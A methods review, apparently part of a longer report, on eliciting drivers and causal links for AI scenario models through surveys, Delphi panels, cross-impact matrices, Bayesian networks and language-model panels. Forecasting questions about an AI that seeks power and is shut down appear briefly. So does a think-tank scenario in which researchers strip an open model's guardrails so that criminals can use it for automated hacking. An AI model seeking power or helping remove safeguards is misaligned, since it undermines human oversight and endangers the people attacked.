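| Race dynamics | Impact (0–100) | Likelihood (0–100) |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperation | 13 | 37 |
| Isolation | 60 | 49 |
| Monopolization | 71 | 63 |
| Arms race | 86 | 67 |

The likelihoods add up to 216, so they can't be probabilities of four mutually exclusive states. The scores for the three time ranges for the arrival of advanced AI also add up to more than 100, with 42 for under 20 years, 66 for 20 to 40 and 43 for over 40. The researchers had told respondents to judge each condition independently. A model builder could divide each score by the total, giving 28, 44 and 28 percent for the time ranges, but that assumes respondents used the scale in proportion to probability, so it is safer to read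 the scores as a rough ranking.

The survey ratings can't supply causal links either. Kilian and colleagues fill each cell of their matrix by averaging the separate ratings of two conditions, and they didn't ask respondents how one would affect the other. The survey does provide a broad checklist and some evidence about which states people consider serious. It also gives a reason to record who answered, since respondents with basic knowledge gave scattered and often extreme ratings, while more experienced ones stayed closer to the average.

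### The Delphi method

A ratings survey usually collects only one set of answers. The Delphi method, which the RAND Corporation developed for forecasting, has experts answer anonymously over several rounds. Between rounds, the organisers show them a summary of everyone's answers and reasons, and the experts can respond or revise their answers. Anonymity makes it easier to disagree with a famous colleague, and exchanging reasons can clear up disagreements that arise only because experts read a question differently.

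Gruetzemacher, Dorner and colleagues (2020) used the method to build a list from scratch in *Forecasting AI Progress*. They invited 32 experts, of whom 15 took part. In the first round, the experts answered open questions, such as what researchers who forecast AI progress should prioritise. Four facilitators merged duplicate answers, grouped the rest by theme and sent them back for discussion. In the second round, 12 of the 15 scored each item from 1 to 5 for importance and feasibility.

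The study asked about research questions and forecasting methods, so it produced no drivers, but its design would work for them. Facilitators would open by asking "What could change how AI develops?", merge the answers, and have participants score the results. They would need to merge carefully, because filing "export controls" under "regulation" removes a driver before anyone scores it. The study's scores are also uncertain, since most items had fewer than ten ratings and a few had only two. Scoring feasibility separately from importance was a good idea. Participants gave the question of how effective long-term forecasting can be 4.1 for importance but 2.1 for feasibility, the lowest feasibility score of any question. Someone building a scenario model could similarly ask how important a driver is and, separately, how easy its state is to observe.

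More recent Delphi studies are larger or have different aims. For *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) surveyed 272 experts over three rounds in late 2025. The experts rated a list of 24 risks they were given, looking at the next five years, and gave written reasons. Competitive dynamics, meaning a race between AI developers or states, tied for the highest average severity, at 3.49 out of 5.

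Some of the listed risks, such as competitive dynamics, are drivers, while others, such as false information, are closer to outcomes. The definition of competitive dynamics that the experts received also includes a causal claim, that competition makes developers more likely to release unsafe systems. This claim is close to the link from R to W in the five-factor example, but it came from whoever wrote the list. The 272 experts judged how severe the resulting harm would be. Their written reasons are probably more useful to a model builder than their scores, because experts can mention causes there that are missing from the list.

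*Governing rapid technological change* (2025) reports a two-round "Policy Delphi" held with 29 European AI experts in mid-2024 to bring out conflicts between their views on AI governance rather than to reach consensus. This approach suits the search for drivers better than a consensus study does, because a factor that only a minority considers important may still belong in the model. Consensus is more useful later, when participants have to agree on what each driver means.

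Ratings also go out of date. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) reports that the median date for human-level AI in one series of expert surveys moved from 2061 to 2047 within a few years. FRI's Longitudinal Expert AI Panel questions the same experts repeatedly, so researchers can see when individuals change their forecasts. Comparing those changes with events would show what leads people to revise their forecasts, which may differ from what they expect to. In the conditional trees project, two superforecasters roughly quadrupled their estimates of extinction risk between July 2023 and early 2024, either because of events in those months or because of the exercise itself.

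### Whose list to use

The methods can rank the same driver very differently. An arms race ranked second for impact among Kilian and colleagues' 47 conditions, and Saeri and colleagues' experts ranked competitive dynamics joint first. Yet in FRI's study, a question about an AI arms race had a low value of information for both superforecasters and experts.

The most likely explanation is that the three groups answered different questions. Kilian and Saeri asked about a broad range of harms, while FRI asked only about extinction. FRI's question also awkwardly combined two conditions, since it could resolve "yes" because of high government spending in the United States and China, or because of heavy private investment with no dominant company. Someone modeling large-scale harm should keep rivalry in the model. Model builders in general should check which outcome a list of drivers was made for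 before borrowing from it.

The results also depend on who is asked. FRI found its experts through its funders and personal contacts. Thirteen of the 21 put the risk of extinction above 10 percent, and only one put it below 1 percent. McCaslin and colleagues later asked 11 experts who were worried about extinction to rate some of the questions, and four to six of them rated each one. The table compares their ratings with those of the eight superforecasters, who were all sceptical of the risk. The figures are average shares of the maximum VOI.

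| Question | Sceptical superforecasters | Concerned experts |
|---|---|---|
| AI locks many people out of money, votes or movement (2030) | 3.55% | 1.26% |
| Developers shut down an AI that seeks power (2050) | 1.59% | 3.00% |
| Extinction-level pathogens become feasible (2030) | 1.37% | 0.18% |
| High AI investment, weak safety indicators (2070) | 0.54% | 10.19% |
| No aligned general AI exists (2070) | 0.37% | 14.71% |
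| AI arms race (2030) | 0.26% | 0.37% |

The two groups even disagreed about the direction of one link. If no aligned general AI exists by 2070, meaning none that is both highly capable and reliably does what people intend, the experts' estimates of extinction risk would rise on average to 1.5 times their starting level, while the superforecasters' would fall to 0.8 times. McCaslin and colleagues suggest that the superforecasters pictured a world with no general AI at all. The question combined two drivers, whether general AI exists and whether it is aligned, and each group had a different one in mind, so the builder should separate them.

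The Forecasting Research Institute's *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (2024) studied this kind of disagreement through an adversarial collaboration, in which opponents work together to find out why they disagree. In spring 2023, 11 people who were concerned about AI and 11 sceptics, nine of them superforecasters, spent eight weeks reading and arguing. The concerned group's median estimate of the chance of an AI-caused existential catastrophe by 2100 fell from 25 to 20 percent, while the sceptics' median rose from 0.10 to 0.12 percent.

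The concerned group's cruxes were mostly about alignment and progress in alignment research, while the sceptics looked for evidence that lethal technologies were being developed or that AI systems were seeking power in harmful ways. Popular topics such as AI's near-term economic effects were weak cruxes for both groups. By the participants' own estimates, the answer to one of the best questions resolving by 2030 would close only about 5 percent of the gap between the groups. Another highly informative question for both groups was whether their peers would change their minds about AI risk. Such a change may be a good indicator of evidence still to come, but it is unlikely to cause a catastrophe.

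The participants' explanations are more helpful to someone building a scenario model. Both groups thought AI that outperforms people at almost all economically relevant thinking would probably exist by 2100, with a median probability of 88 percent among the concerned and 90 percent among the sceptics. They disagreed about how soon far more capable systems would follow, how often AI would develop dangerous goals, how hard it would remain to kill everyone, and how well society would respond. Both groups can accept these four candidate drivers as relevant, even if they disagree about the numbers.

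Combining the lists is harder when people divide the world up differently. Hickman and Agrawal, in *The promise of conditional forecasting for parameterizing our models of the world*, use "primitives" to mean the basic concepts a person thinks with. One person might think in terms of "institutional competence" and expect a government that handles one crisis well to handle the next one well too. Another might treat the two crises as separate. The first person needs one driver and the second needs two, so a model that includes both lists unchanged will count competence three times. Hickman and Agrawal suggest that people forecast on each other's trees, which shows whether they disagree about the concepts, the probabilities or the connections.

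A sensible procedure is to include every driver that either camp considers important, record who proposed it, merge two drivers only when their proposers agree that they mean the same thing, and run the model separately with each camp's probabilities. Averaging the ratings first would be a mistake because, with so few people, one person's high rating may reflect a wider school of thought or just an odd opinion, and the average hides both possibilities.

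Language models may help to fill gaps in the list. At the forecasting conference Manifest 2023, Hickman and Agrawal asked half the participants to write cruxes for hard questions, such as what share of married couples worldwide will be same-sex in 2050. The other half made forecasts to judge these cruxes and others written by a version of GPT-3.5 trained for the task, without knowing which were which. Based on these forecasts, the model's cruxes were more informative on average than the human ones. The test was very small and the model is now long out of date, and Hickman and Agrawal want more rigorous experiments.

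Bertolotti and Mari (2025), in *An LLM-based Delphi Study to Predict GenAI Evolution*, replaced the whole expert panel with language models. The resulting factors included geopolitical tensions, economic disparities and regulation, which someone building a scenario model could easily have found in published work. Because language models learn from such work, their agreement with it is not independent support for a driver. Their suggestions are useful when they include something the experts missed, and the experts can then judge whether it belongs in the scenario model.

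## Asking experts how drivers affect one another

Once experts have agreed on a list of drivers, a model builder has to find out how each driver affects the others. The builder can ask experts for probabilities, scores on a rough scale, or a causal graph with a probability table for each driver.

### Cross-impact analysis

Gordon and Helmer turned their card game into a general method, cross-impact analysis, in 1966. Experts first give each event a probability, then fill in a matrix of how each event would change the others. In the version Gordon describes, a computer picks an event at random, uses a random number to determine whether it happens, and adjusts the probabilities of the remaining events. It repeats these steps until every event has been decided, then runs the whole process again many times. The share of runs in which an event happens is its new probability, which takes into account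 the influence of the other events. To test a policy, the user changes one of the inputs and repeats the analysis.

The program usually adjusts odds rather than probabilities. In Gordon's illustration, the probability of event 1 rises from 0.25 to 0.60, which multiplies its odds by 4.5 (from 1:3 to 3:2). If an earlier event in a run has already cut that probability to 0.10, multiplying the odds by 4.5 raises it to 0.33. The experts never considered that situation, so the 0.33 depends on the assumption that an influence always multiplies the odds by the same amount.

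### When the answers contradict each other

Experts fill in the cells one at a time, but the laws of probability tie the cells together. In the five-factor example, suppose an expert gives automated research (A) a probability of 0.4 and escalating rivalry (R) a probability of 0.3, and then says that rivalry has a 0.9 chance of escalating if automated research arrives. That is impossible, because A and R cannot happen together more often than R happens at all:

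P(R | A) = P(R and A) / P(A) ≤ P(R) / P(A) = 0.3 / 0.4 = 0.75

An answer of 0.9 implies a 36 percent chance of both automated research and rivalry, but the expert gave rivalry only a 30 percent chance overall. For both figures to hold, the chance of rivalry if research is not automated would have to be minus 10 percent.

The expert could lower the 0.9 to 0.75, raise P(R) to 0.36 or cut P(A) to 0.33. Each change only just removes the contradiction, and leaves a model in which rivalry never escalates without automated research. Few experts believe that, so a sensible revision would change more. For example, a 0.6 chance of escalation with automated research and a 0.1 chance without it keeps P(R) at 0.3, since 0.4 × 0.6 + 0.6 × 0.1 = 0.3.

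An expert's answers for the two directions of a pair can also contradict each other. If P(R | A) is 0.6, then P(A | R) must be 0.6 × 0.4 / 0.3 = 0.8, but the matrix has a separate cell for it, where the expert may enter a different number. For 25 drivers, a matrix of conditional probabilities has 600 cells, of which the experts can choose only 300 freely once they have given the 25 starting probabilities. A matrix can also be inconsistent as a whole even when every pair is possible. If a treaty (T) has a probability of 0.4 and no two of A, R and T can happen together, each pair passes the test, but the three probabilities add up to 1.1.

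Model builders have several ways to make the experts' probabilities consistent. They can calculate the permitted range for each cell and show it to the expert before asking for an estimate. They can also run the simulation, compare how often each event happens with its original probability, and adjust the inputs until the two match. SMIC, which Duperrin and Godet developed in France in 1974, uses a computer to look for a coherent set of probabilities as close as possible to the experts' answers.

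Automatic repair can produce claims that nobody made. Minimising the total squared change to the three numbers above gives about 0.37 for A, 0.33 for R and 0.89 for R given A. These are all close to the expert's answers, but they again imply that rivalry never escalates without automated research. Showing the expert the contradiction is better, at least for the links that matter most.

The expert may also have been estimating how likely rivalry would be to escalate if someone made automated research happen. Suppose that 40 of 100 possible futures have automated research and 30 have escalating rivalry. Even if all 30 are among the 40, rivalry escalates in only 75 percent of the futures with automated research, so the conditional probability P(R | A) cannot be 0.9. But if someone forced automated research on the other 60 futures, rivalry could in principle escalate in all of them too, making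 90 out of 100. The interventional probability P(R | do A) could therefore just reach 0.9. The builder should ask which probability the expert meant before correcting the estimate.

### Cross-impact balances

In Wolfgang Weimer-Jehle's cross-impact balances method (2006), experts score each influence from −3 (strongly hinders) to +3 (strongly supports) instead of estimating probabilities. The scores do not have to obey the laws of probability, so they cannot be inconsistent in the way just described.

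Here is a full matrix for A, R and T, with invented scores. Unlike the original five-factor graph, it includes the effects of a treaty on rivalry and research, and of automated research on rivalry. Each row is a state of one driver, and each score is how strongly that state supports "yes" for another driver. Support for "no" is the same number with the opposite sign.

| State | Automated research (A) | Escalating rivalry (R) | Treaty (T) |
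|---|---|---|---|
| A: yes | – | +1 | 0 |
| A: no | – | −1 | 0 |
| R: yes | +2 | – | −3 |
| R: no | −1 | – | +1 |
| T: yes | −2 | −2 | – |
| T: no | +1 | +1 | – |

To test a combination of states, the builder adds up the support each driver gets from the states of the others. For example, a race scenario combines automated research, escalating rivalry and no treaty. Automated research (A) gets +2 from rivalry and +1 from the absence of a treaty, so its "yes" state totals +3. A combination is self-consistent if every driver is in its best-supported state, with ties allowed. The next table shows the results for all eight combinations.

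| A | R | T | Support for A | Support for R | Support for T | Drivers in the wrong state |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| yes | yes | no | +3 | +2 | −3 | none |
| no | no | yes | −3 | −3 | +1 | none |
| no | no | no | 0 | 0 | +1 | T |
| no | yes | no | +3 | 0 | −3 | A |
| yes | no | yes | −3 | −1 | +1 | A |
| yes | no | no | 0 | +2 | +1 | R, T |
| no | yes | yes | 0 | −3 | −3 | R, T |
| yes | yes | yes | 0 | −1 | −3 | R, T |

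Two combinations remain: the race, and a calm world with a treaty and no automated research. The method does not give their probabilities. A builder can start from each of the eight combinations and repeatedly move every driver to its best-supported state, leaving a driver unchanged if there is a tie. Four starting points lead to the treaty, two lead to the race, and the other two alternate indefinitely. This does not give the treaty a 50 percent chance, because there is no reason to assume that the eight starting points are equally likely.

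The endless cycle begins with automated research but neither rivalry nor a treaty. Rivalry and the treaty both have positive support, so both switch on at once, and then each removes the other's support. If they switch one at a time, the cycle disappears, and the result is the race if rivalry escalates first or the calm world if a treaty comes first. The scores don't show which is faster, so the builder also has to ask the experts about delays.

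Changing a single cell can also change the result. In the matrix, calm relations favour a treaty (+1). An expert might argue that governments with no quarrel have little reason to negotiate, and score it −1. The treaty world then fails the test, and a world in which nothing happens passes because of two ties. With so few drivers, the builder can easily check every cell this way, and should do so before saying whether a treaty is plausible.

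### Building a Bayesian network as a group

A Bayesian network also avoids contradictions, but keeps the probabilities. In the five-factor graph, the arrow runs from R to A, so the experts estimate P(R), P(A | R) and P(A | not R). Any three numbers between 0 and 1 are compatible. If they choose 0.3, 0.8 and 0.23, then P(A) is about 0.4 and P(R | A) is about 0.6, and nobody has to estimate either. The drawback is that an expert's confusion no longer shows up as a contradiction.

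*BARD* (Nicholson, Korb and colleagues, 2020) describes an online system that guides a group through building a network in six steps. The members explore the problem, choose the variables, draw the arrows, fill in the probability tables, try the finished network on particular cases and write a report. They use pseudonyms, and at each step they work alone before they can see anyone else's answer. A facilitator combines their work into a group version. The system uses a looser form of the Delphi method. Members move on at their own pace and see one another's answers directly, which may bring back some of the social pressure that Delphi was meant to remove.

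Experts should agree on the graph before they fill in the probability tables, because a table only makes sense for a particular graph. If one expert thinks rivalry affects the treaty and another thinks the treaty affects rivalry, they are filling in different tables, and averaging the tables is meaningless. Nicholson and Korb recommend starting with the outcome of interest and a few factors close to it, then adding a few more factors at a time and checking the network after each addition.

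Members can fill in the tables with percentages or with phrases such as "very likely", each of which stands for a range. If someone leaves an entry blank, BARD spreads the unused probability evenly. For a yes/no driver with nothing filled in, that means 50 percent, which would be a very high estimate of the chance of a treaty between rivals. A builder should mark blank entries as missing.

Even when all the experts accept the same graph, averaging their probability tables gives a different result from averaging their forecasts. Suppose one expert puts both P(R) and P(A | R) at 0.2, and another puts both at 0.8. Their probabilities that both events happen are 0.04 and 0.64, which average 0.34. Averaging the tables first gives 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25. BARD's facilitators may combine several members' work or adopt one person's, and the group can also use the network or report that its members rated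 highest. Choosing one person's work keeps that person's set of beliefs intact but discards the disagreement among members.

### What the BARD experiments measured

*Individuals vs. BARD* describes a randomised trial that began with 256 people. The researchers assigned 198 to 25 BARD teams and 58 to work alone with Google's office software. Those working alone also learned pen-and-paper methods that could, in principle, solve every problem exactly. Over five weeks, both groups wrote reports on three probability puzzles, two of them in two parts. Markers did not know which group had produced a report, although the BARD reports had a recognisable template. When the researchers disguised some reports as the other group's, the scores did not detectably change.

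| Problem | Individuals' average | BARD teams' average | Maximum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smoking and cancer | 3.5 | 7.4 | 13 |
| Kernel error, part 1 | 4.1 | 8.4 | 18 |
| Kernel error, part 2 | 2.8 | 9.8 | 16 |
| Cyberattack, part 1 | 2.2 | 5.0 | 22 |
| Cyberattack, part 2 | 3.0 | 5.4 | 16 |

The teams scored higher on every problem, by 1.4 to 2.2 standard deviations of the individuals' scores. Their scores were still modest, partly because markers gave points for specific pieces of explanation that people often leave out. About half the participants in each group dropped out before the end.

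The trial compared teams that had software with individuals who did not, so it cannot separate the effect of the software from the effect of teamwork. *Widening Access to Bayesian Problem Solving* tested the software on individuals. Twenty-nine people using a solo version earned 48 percent of the available points, against 32 percent for 30 people given only generic advice on reasoning. In the team trial, the teams earned 41 percent and the individuals 17 percent. The larger gap in the team trial suggests that working together helped, but the solo experiment also involved different people, who were tested in a laboratory and paid for good answers.

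Bolger, Nyberg and colleagues tested graph sharing more directly in *Improving the production and evaluation of structural models using a Delphi process*. Participants drew the causal structure for two problems, rated six other people's graphs and could then revise their own. Both the revised graphs and the top-rated ones matched a correct answer prepared in advance significantly better than the first attempts did. Rating was quicker and easier than revising, and it worked better. But the participants chose their variables from a list, and the researchers had selected the six graphs beforehand, so a live group starting from nothing may gain less.

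All of these problems had known answers, and in the team trial the problem statements also supplied the probabilities. The experiments therefore support using a structured process to draw a graph and reason with it, but they provide no evidence about whether experts can estimate the probabilities, which is the harder part for drivers such as a treaty or automated research. *Individuals vs. BARD* puts a test of probability estimation first on its list of further research.

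### Counting an effect twice

In the five-factor example, rivalry (R) makes a serious incident (W) more likely in two ways. It directly shortens testing, and it speeds up automated research, which also causes incidents. In the earlier figures, rivalry raises the chance of automated research from 23 to 80 percent, or 57 points. Suppose automated research raises the chance of an incident by 35 points and shortened testing adds 10. The indirect effect through automated research is then 0.57 × 35, or about 20 points, so the total effect is about 30 points.

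An expert asked how much rivalry raises the chance of an incident will probably give the total effect, 30 percentage points, which already includes the effect through automated research. If the builder enters 30 as the direct link, the model adds the indirect effect again and gets 50. Cross-impact analysis is prone to this double counting because its usual question leads experts to give the total effect. Cross-impact balances have the same weakness unless the experts know to score only direct influences.

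A Bayesian network gives better protection because the expert fills in its table for W by estimating the chance of an incident with and without rivalry while automated research stays the same, and so has to give the 10 points separately. This works only if the graph includes the intermediate step. Users of the other methods can also ask, "If automated research were already here, how much difference would rivalry still make?"

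### Feedback loops

Matrices can include loops without special treatment because they have a separate cell for each direction of influence between two drivers. The balance example has several loops, including one in which a treaty calms rivalry and calmer relations make a treaty more likely. But a matrix without dates cannot show how a loop unfolds over time, and in that example the order of events determined whether the outcome was a race or a treaty.

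The builder of a Bayesian network has to split the drivers by date. If A, R and T in one period each depend on all three in the period before, each needs a table with eight entries. That makes 24 probabilities if the same tables hold in every period and the starting state is known. The balance matrix also has 24 scores for these drivers, but half of them are the other half with the sign reversed. Building the network takes more careful thought, but unlike the matrix, it can be used to calculate how likely a treaty is by a given date.

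For a large model, it seems reasonable to use the scores to find the important loops and then build a dated network only for those.

### Correlations reported as causes

When a confounder affects two variables, people often mistake the resulting correlation for a direct causal link between them. Nicholson and colleagues argue that causal networks discourage this mistake, partly because analysts have to decide explicitly whether to include each direct arrow.

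The five-factor graph has no link in either direction between automated research and a treaty, but rivalry makes automated research more likely and a treaty less likely. Suppose a treaty has a 5 percent chance if rivalry escalates and a 30 percent chance if it doesn't. From the earlier figures, rivalry has escalated in 60 percent of futures with automated research and in 10 percent of those without. The chance of a treaty is then 0.6 × 5 + 0.4 × 30 = 15 percent with automated research and 0.1 × 5 + 0.9 × 30 = 27.5 percent without. An expert could correctly report that treaties are about half as common where research is automated, and in a matrix that answer would look the same as a causal effect.

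In a network, the expert at least has to choose whether to draw an arrow from A to T, and can see that R affects both. But the software cannot check whether the choice was right. The remedy is to ask about an intervention that changes A without changing R, the common cause. For example, "If a lucky breakthrough automated research next year, with relations between the two countries unchanged, would a treaty become less likely?"

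Networks also help with the reverse problem, where people miss how two causes of the same event interact. In one BARD training exercise, a swimmer's first positive drug test raises the probability that she cheated to 32 percent, and a second raises it to 96 percent. Then her doctor confirms that she was taking a medicine that can trigger the test, and the probability falls to 49 percent. Statisticians call this drop explaining away, and it happens even though the medicine has no effect on whether she cheated. Likewise, evidence that rushed testing caused an incident would weaken the case that automated research did.

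### Four kinds of cause

The standard approach in scenario planning is intuitive logics, in which a group reasons from the present to several different futures. Workshops rarely define "cause", and participants tend to draw the arrows between causes and effects loosely. Derbyshire and Wright (2017), in *Augmenting the intuitive logics scenario planning method*, argue that in practice the approach concentrates too much on what Aristotle called the efficient cause, the event or action that sets off a change, and that planners should also consider his other three kinds of cause.

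For an AI treaty, the efficient cause, or trigger, might be a serious incident. The material cause is what the treaty can draw on, such as computer chips that inspectors can count. The formal cause is the structure that shapes it, including each country's rules for ratification. The final cause is its purpose, perhaps security or protecting a lead over a rival. Experts who are asked only "What would trigger a treaty?" are likely to mention incidents but not inspections.

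The criticism applies to the five-factor example, where the only arrows into T come from rivalry and incidents. A modeller can answer that the example needs more drivers rather than more kinds of link. "Inspectors can verify compliance" is an ordinary yes/no driver, and if making it true would change the chance of a treaty, it is a cause in the interventional sense, whichever of Aristotle's four causes it falls under. On this view, the four causes are a good checklist for finding missing drivers.

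Purposes are harder to represent with causal arrows, because people act on what they expect. A government might negotiate in 2028 because it thinks automated research will arrive in 2030. An arrow from automated research to the negotiations would run backwards in time, so the driver has to be the government's expectation, which can be wrong.

MacKay and Stoyanova (2016), in *Scenario planning with a sociological eye*, extend the argument with social theory, drawing on an exercise about Scotland's future held before the 2014 independence referendum. This fills a gap, because Aristotle's headings sort causes without explaining how governments or firms behave. Bradfield, Derbyshire and Wright (2016), in *The critical role of history in scenario thinking*, also extend it. They want planners to give history a more central place when they reason about the causes of change. Experts could then check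 their claims about treaties against real cases, though history helps less with claims about automated research.

None of this deals with outcomes that nobody has thought of. Derbyshire (2025), in *Adapting Scenario Planning to Create an Expectation for Surprises*, warns that standard risk analysis draws attention to what people already know and can support with evidence, and away from extreme or novel possibilities. Filling in a matrix draws an expert's attention in much the same way, however carefully the builder words the questions about causes.

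### One language model as the whole panel

Filling a large matrix takes a panel days, so a language model is a tempting substitute. In the preprint *AI-Simulated Expert Panels for Socio-Technical Scenarios and Decision Guidance*, Andrew and Alan Ross had one model, Google's Gemini 3 Flash Preview, play all five experts on a German energy panel. The experts covered policy, technology, infrastructure, society and the international context. They were told to argue and not to agree too quickly, but they had to settle on one answer for each item.

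The simulated panel chose 15 drivers with three states each. This gave 210 ordered pairs with nine scores per pair, or 1,890 scores, each with a confidence level from 1 to 5. The panel also added a rule that quick permits help the electricity grid more if public acceptance is high, a three-way interaction that a table of pairs cannot represent. A computer then generated 10,000 pathways from 2025 to 2050, randomly varying each score, with larger changes where the panel was less confident.

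Ross and Ross tested how robust the scenarios were by adding further random errors to the matrix and counting how often each scenario remained consistent. They also disturbed the totals during the simulation to see whether small shocks would push a driver into another state. They kept transcripts of every stage, more than 250,000 words in all, so anyone can look up the reasoning behind a score. They do not report a comparison with human experts, and they note that causal language in the resulting storyline does not mean the workshop established causation.

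The random errors show whether a result depends on the exact scores, but not whether the scores are right. At the highest confidence level, their standard deviation is 0.2 in the early years. Errors of that size will almost never turn a score of +2 negative, even if the true influence is negative. The study's pathways move towards net-zero emissions over time because the panel's judgements imply that they should. This finding describes the model's judgements, and it applies to Germany only to the extent that those judgements are accurate.

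Nor do the five experts count as five independent opinions. A panel is useful largely because its members make different mistakes, which partly cancel out. If n experts are equally accurate and the correlation between their errors is ρ, averaging them is worth as much as averaging this many independent experts:

n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

Five experts whose answers are uncorrelated count as five independent experts. With a correlation of 0.8, they count as 5 / 4.2, or about 1.2. Nobody has measured the correlation for this panel, but it is probably high, because the same model, with the same training data, wrote all five parts as one discussion, without a private first round. Human experts also share sources and assumptions, but they have different careers and can answer separately.

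Ross and Ross mention an alternative, a "council-of-AIs", with a different model for each expert. This would probably reduce the correlation, although the models are trained on much of the same text. Running the same model again would show how much its answers vary by chance, but would not reveal a mistake the model makes every time.

For now, a builder should count the simulated panel as one respondent and use its matrix as a first draft. Human experts could score a random sample of the 210 pairs without seeing the model's answers. If their scores differ in sign from the model's on many links, the experts should fill in the whole matrix themselves. If the scores mostly agree, the experts can focus on the exceptions and on the few cells that change which scenarios remain.

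## Taking drivers and links from published scenarios and foresight reports

A model builder can take drivers and causal claims from the many AI scenarios that governments and think tanks have published. These scenarios often draw on more experts than the builder could recruit.

A model builder can learn from foresight publications what the drivers are, what states they can take, which direction links run and when those links hold, but rarely how strong the links are. These publications describe several ways the future could go so that readers can prepare for them or test their plans, whereas a forecast gives the probability of a precisely worded event and can later be checked for accuracy. GO-Science's *AI 2030 Scenarios* (2024), written for UK policymakers, calls its five scenarios "plausible", meaning only that the experts generally felt they could happen. That could cover a 3 percent chance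 as easily as a 50 percent one. CFG, the Brussels think tank, considered giving its scenarios likelihoods and decided against it.

### Turning a story into claims

CFG's *The future of AI* contains five scenarios with two endings each. In one ending, "Decentralised mayhem", a fictional company called OmniAI publishes a capable AI agent's weights, the numbers anyone needs to run or modify it, in late 2027. OmniAI adds guardrails to stop people retraining the agent for harm, but a research collective breaks them in December. Criminals use the freed agents for automated hacking, ransomware hits small firms and local governments, and relations between the major powers worsen. By mid-2028 the United States, the EU and China have banned the open publication of large models.

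The builder starts by marking every sentence that claims one thing affects another. Verbs such as "ignite" and "overwhelm" make some of these sentences easy to spot. But the link a treaty modeller would care about most is implied only by the order of events: attackers compromise thousands of American servers, and in the next paragraph governments pass the bans. The builder should record the link from the attacks to the bans as inferred.

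The builder then has to split many causal sentences into separate claims. CFG writes of the hacking agents, "Even if the bots' insights are shallow, their sheer volume overwhelms unprotected systems". A reader could agree that AI agents will launch many more attacks and still doubt that unskilled attacks get through, so the sentence contains at least two claims. The builder can stop splitting when nobody could sensibly accept one part of a claim and reject the rest.

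| Claim | Condition | Basis in the story |
|---|---|---|
| Removing an open model's guardrails increases automated hacking | The model stays capable without them | Stated |
| More automated hacking increases successful attacks | Defences are weak | Stated |
| Successful attacks worsen relations between major powers | None given | Unclear, because CFG says only that one happens "as" the other does |
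| Bad relations make governments tolerate attacks on their rivals | None given | Inferred |
| Successful attacks lead to bans on publishing large models | None given | Inferred from the order of events |

Comparing endings makes conditions easier to find. In the alternative ending, "A bright winter", cybercrime also rises but does much less damage. Large firms and essential services have strong defences, and the newest AI agents are less reliable. Either difference could explain the milder outcome, so both are possible conditions, but the comparison doesn't show which matters more.

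The cause can also be hard to identify. *Identifying economic narratives in large text corpora* (2025) includes a codebook for newspaper articles that requires coders to separate the effect of a statement from the effect of what it describes. In "A bright winter", a chief executive mentions a possible "AI winter" after a disappointing training run, and AI stocks crash. A more discreet executive could have prevented the crash if the remark caused it, but would only have delayed it if the poor results did. The codebook also excludes claims that one thing does *not* cause another, but a scenario modeller should keep them because they justify leaving a link out.

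Then the builder merges duplicates. "Cybercrime", "digital chaos" and "ransomware attacks" can probably share one driver. The bans resemble the treaty (T) in the five-factor example, but they need their own driver because they are parallel national laws, which may be much easier to pass than a binding agreement. Each driver also needs a checkable definition. For example, CFG counts misuse as large-scale if it causes more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in damage or a change of more than 3 percent in election outcomes. The misuse in CFG's own story might not qualify, since the only figure given for damage is "billions".

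This passage adds a link that the five-factor example lacked, from serious incidents (W) to rivalry (R). Since rivalry already makes incidents more likely, the two now form a loop. Another part of the same CFG scenario contradicts the example's link from rivalry to faster automated research (A). In that part, a trade war between the United States and China makes American data centres more expensive, and geopolitical tension deters investors. Both effects can be right if R is split into two drivers, a trade conflict and a state-funded race.

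The builder should keep the source and the exact quotation with every link. Causal Map (2025), which makes software for coding causal claims in text, treats a link as a record that somebody claims X influences Y. This suits scenarios because a sentence in a story about 2028 is evidence only of what its writers believe about the world.

### How reliably people and language models extract links

People who read the same text often draw different causal graphs. In *From Variance to Invariance*, Huang, Weinig and colleagues (2026) had economics students mark the causes of inflation in news articles. In a pilot study, they traced errors to vague guidelines, misunderstood categories, and category definitions that careful readers could interpret differently. Repeated group discussions reduced these errors. Some differences are not errors, because one article can support several reasonable graphs.

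Reported agreement also depends on how researchers measure it. Suppose two coders each draw five links and have one in common. A lenient measure that requires only some overlap between the graphs counts this as perfect agreement. Measuring the share of links in common gives 1 out of 9 distinct links, or 11 percent, and a measure that requires identical graphs gives zero. Huang and colleagues found that the lenient measures overstate reliability. They also found less variation when comparing only an event's immediate neighbours than when comparing whole graphs, so a builder can have more confidence in the direct causes of an outcome than in a long chain.

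Language models now agree on the causal links in a text about as often as trained people do, at least for short texts. In *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI* (2026), Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 separately coded students' explanations of how using AI affects learning. When one model found a link with a particular sign, the other found it too 73 percent of the time. The figure was 77 percent for human coders in a study of explanations of inflation, and random coding would have given 22 percent. This agreement shows consistency but not accuracy, because two models can misread a sentence in the same way.

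To test accuracy, Causal Map had GPT-4 extract causal claims from about 15 pages of interviews about an agriculture and nutrition programme, and people then checked each link. They rated 84 percent of 180 links fully correct when the model chose its own labels, and 87 percent of 172 when it had a partial list of labels from earlier human coding. The sample was small and fairly easy. Causal Map also instructed the model to ignore hypothetical claims. Almost every claim in a scenario is hypothetical, so these figures may not apply to scenarios.

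Extracting causal links from long documents is harder. In *Can Large Language Models Infer Causal Relationships from Real-World Text?*, Saklad, Chadha and colleagues (2025) had ten language models read 292 academic papers, each built around a causal diagram, and reconstruct the diagram from the text alone. The average diagram had 25 factors and 37 links. Claude Opus 4.5, the best model overall, scored 0.85 out of 1 for whether its links were valid but only 0.31 for how much of the real diagram it recovered. Part of the shortfall was unavoidable because about 12 percent of the factors never appeared in the text. Later models may do better. The models reversed the direction of fewer than 1.1 percent of the links they matched.

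Short passages produce the opposite problem. *Benchmarking System Dynamics AI Assistants* (Leitch, 2026) found that commercial models extracted the correct diagram for 21 to 24 of the 24 short descriptions. But when a test set a maximum number of links, they added links that weren't there 33 percent of the time. The paper also tested whether models could add new material to an existing diagram without damaging it, which a builder has to do with every new report. Scores ranged from one to eight out of eight.

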